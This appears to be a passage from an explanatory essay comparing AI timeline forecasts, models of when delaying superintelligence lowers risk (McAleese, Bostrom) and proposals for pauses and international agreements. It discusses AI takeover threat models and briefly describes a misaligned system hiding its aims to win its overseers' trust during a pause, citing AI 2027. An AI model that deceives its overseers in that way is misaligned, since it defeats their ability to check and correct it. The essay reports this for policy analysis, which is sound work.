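The note gives 0.14 for the first researcher's 2045 figure, but the four chances listed there multiply to 0.16. Both researchers rated 2035 highest. They thought a sudden advance in 2027 would make it easier for a small group to seize power, and that by 2045 authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence over AI.

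Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 by one estimate and 54% more by the other. Someone has more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by correspondingly more. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably could, but that donors probably couldn't, because new projects would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. So it recommends that donors aim for dates nearer 2035. For work on how good the future will be, it tentatively favours dates ten or more years away, when it expects humanity to have a better chance of avoiding a takeover.

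These comparisons leave out how likely each date is. Someone might be able to cut the risk of takeover by 0.2 points in the 2027 case but only 0.1 points in the 2035 case. On the first researcher's figures, those reductions are worth 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042 and 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027. If 2027 and 2035 were the only possible dates, this person should prepare for 2027 if its probability were above about 39%.

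Forethought described some of the inputs as "illegible guesses" and said that estimates made on another day could easily have put 2027 first. The figures are too weak to base a career on, but they show that counting only the risk someone can remove leaves out part of the value, and that a donor and a researcher with identical forecasts can reasonably prioritize different dates.

### When waiting lowers the total risk

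People can also try to change when powerful AI arrives. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war, accumulate every year. Step risks come once, as when people build the first superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make that step safe, but state risks build up in the meantime, and other step risks, such as engineered diseases, may come first.

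McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. He used Ord's estimates to put state risks at 0.003% a year and step risks other than AI at about 8% a century. If those step risks are spread evenly over the century, the total risk from everything except AI is about 0.09% a year.

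The table shows the total risk after different delays. The last column uses a much more dangerous world than Ord's estimates imply.

| Delay | Risk from AI | Total with other risks at 0.003% a year | Total at 0.09% a year | Total at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 40% | 40% | 41% | 51% |
| 30 years | 20% | 20% | 22% | 56% |
| 50 years | 0% | 0.1% | 4% | 64% |

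By McAleese's rule, delaying AI lowers total risk if AI risk falls by more each year than the other risks add. If AI risk falls by about one percentage point a year, delay lowers the total as long as the other risks are below about 1% a year. The exact threshold is just under 2% when AI risk is 50%, because AI would have destroyed half of the futures lost to other risks anyway. Ord's 0.09% is far below both figures.

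The case for a long delay depends mostly on the guess that research removes one percentage point of AI risk every year. If AI risk were 10% and research removed only 0.05 points a year, the other risks would add about 0.08 points a year, so waiting would increase the total risk. McAleese also expects the benefits of research to diminish eventually. If chips kept improving during a delay, small groups might become able to build superintelligence, which would make its eventual development more dangerous. Slowing other dangerous technologies during the delay would make waiting safer.

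### When waiting costs lives

McAleese's model leaves out ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want it built if they care only about the length and quality of existing people's lives. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation.

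In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because their risk of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This threshold applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching.

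If people can wait while researchers make AI safer, the best delay in years is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the risk if the launch happens today, *r* is the rate at which that risk declines, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The formula gives these delays.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 2% of itself a year | By 10% | By 50% |
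|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Very slow progress often makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

McAleese's starting figures, a 50% risk that falls by one point in the first year, correspond to the "none" entry in the 50% row. They therefore support a delay of decades in McAleese's model but an immediate launch in Bostrom's. The results differ because McAleese treats the downside of waiting as a 0.09% yearly chance of some other catastrophe, while Bostrom treats it as a 2.5% yearly chance of death for each person.

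That 2.5% death rate is too high for short delays because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people now alive are decades from old age. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. On McAleese's figures, waiting a year gives each person an average of 14 extra years through lower AI risk, plus the year itself. At a 2.5% death rate, each person also loses an average of 17.5 years, because some people who would have survived the launch die before it. At 0.76%, the loss is only about 5 years, so even people who care only about those now alive should wait, at least at first.

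Concern for future generations also favours waiting. Even at the 2.5% death rate, the first year of delay is worthwhile if losing all future generations would be about a fifth as bad as losing everyone alive. Bostrom left future generations for later work, and he doesn't claim that his paper settles what policy should be.

The best delay before launch also depends on other assumptions. It is usually longer for people who care less about the distant future, or who value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Old and sick people gain more from an early launch than young and healthy ones. Bostrom expects safety research to progress much faster in the first months after developers have a system capable enough to launch than in the years before, because they can then test the system directly and use it to help with the research. He therefore recommends going "swift to harbor, slow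 to berth", which means reaching that capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

This advice works only if developers can control the system while they study it. A misaligned system that hides its aims could use those months to win its overseers' trust, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Bostrom acknowledges that a pause by the leading developer lasts only until a competitor catches up, and estimates that current leads are a few months.

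In the online discussion of the paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a count of healthy years leaves out. Bostrom agreed that people want these things, but said that concern for elderly parents favours speed, while concern for children favours delay. Another commenter thought that a nearly aligned AI might leave most people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Others asked why research on ageing without superintelligence had such a small role in the paper. Bostrom accepted that a breakthrough in that research would justify a longer wait, since fewer people would die during it.

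Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk. An ageing chief executive who decides when to launch may therefore choose a date that serves their own interests much better than those of later generations.

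### Proposals to slow down

When the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI. They preferred an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that a misaligned one would be very dangerous to use for building its successors. They also thought China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

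The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China sign a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They hold AI to roughly the level of top human experts in the early 2030s, then pause while researchers work on alignment. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let each country take its time without fearing that the other was cutting corners. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that even this slowdown would feel faster than any earlier period in history. In the scenario, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s.

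Under the deal described in *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country would first declare its computing infrastructure and all new training runs would stop, probably with checks that data centres were only running existing models. The summary argues against a permanent halt because the agreement would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps at a worse time, and because a longer halt gives secret projects more time to succeed.

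*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, with no fixed end date. People could keep using current AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits, harm to markets, the loss of America's lead and a risk of authoritarian control. Bostrom adds that a pause could push development into secret military programmes, or come so early that people refuse a later pause that they need.

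The *AI 2040* plan depends on American leaders accepting by 2028 that AI policy and relations with China are inseparable, but one reader of the launch post thought they might take over the AI companies instead. The plan's dates have also become a problem. A deal in 2029 would come in time if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but it might come two years too late if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027. The November proposal therefore starts with the companies, which could stop sooner than governments could negotiate.

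Companies have reasons not to stop alone. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in a 12 September essay to slow down. At the time, the company was speeding up its own AI development and preparing to sell shares to the public. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that people linked to OpenAI and SpaceX also want a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed.

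### The government calendar

Governments are working to a slower schedule. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. A week later, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a compact on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

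| Date | Forecast or plan |
|---|---|
| During 2027 | The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown |
| During 2027 | Britain seeks a compact through the G20 |
| November 2027 | Guterres's deadline for a framework |
| December 2027 | Probable point of no return in *AI 2027* |
| 2029 | The United States and China sign a deal in *AI 2040* |

If a Superhuman AI Researcher is certain to arrive in 2027 and equally likely to do so on any day of the year, it has about a 90% chance of arriving before Guterres's deadline. Even a framework agreed on time would need inspectors, national laws and some way to deal with countries that refused to join. Someone who accepts Ord's median of 2038 would expect to have about ten years after the deadline to fix a weak first agreement.

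### What a wrong forecast would cost

Preparing for powerful AI in 2027 has drawbacks if it comes later. Students may have given up doctorates that would have made them more useful in 2035, and funders may have neglected institutions that take ten years to build. An unnecessary one-year pause would delay new medicines, though it would cause far fewer than 62 million deaths, because AI could not prevent every death and treatments take time to test and distribute. Ord also worries that if 2027 passes without a transformation, people who took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction may dismiss later warnings.

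Ignoring a correct forecast could do far more harm than acting on a wrong one, because a catastrophe can't be undone. But that doesn't justify every precaution. The following table gives the risk of catastrophe in an invented case where emergency measures help if powerful AI arrives in 2027 but discredit later safety efforts if it doesn't.

| | Powerful AI arrives in 2027 | It arrives later |
|---|---|---|
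| Emergency measures now | 8% | 5.5% |
| No emergency measures | 10% | 5% |

The measures remove two points of risk if the forecast is right and add half a point if it is wrong. They lower the overall risk if the chance of arrival in 2027 is above 20%. If they instead added two points when the forecast was wrong, the chance would have to be above 50%.

People who disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive in 2027 can still agree on measures that would do little harm if the forecast proved wrong. Governments could develop ways to verify a pause before deciding whether to have one, and companies could agree in advance on what test results would make them stop. Governments could also require companies to show inspectors the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so inspecting it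 might not settle the question. But inspection would take little effort, and the evidence bears directly on whether the probability of powerful AI in 2027 is closer to 5% or 50%.
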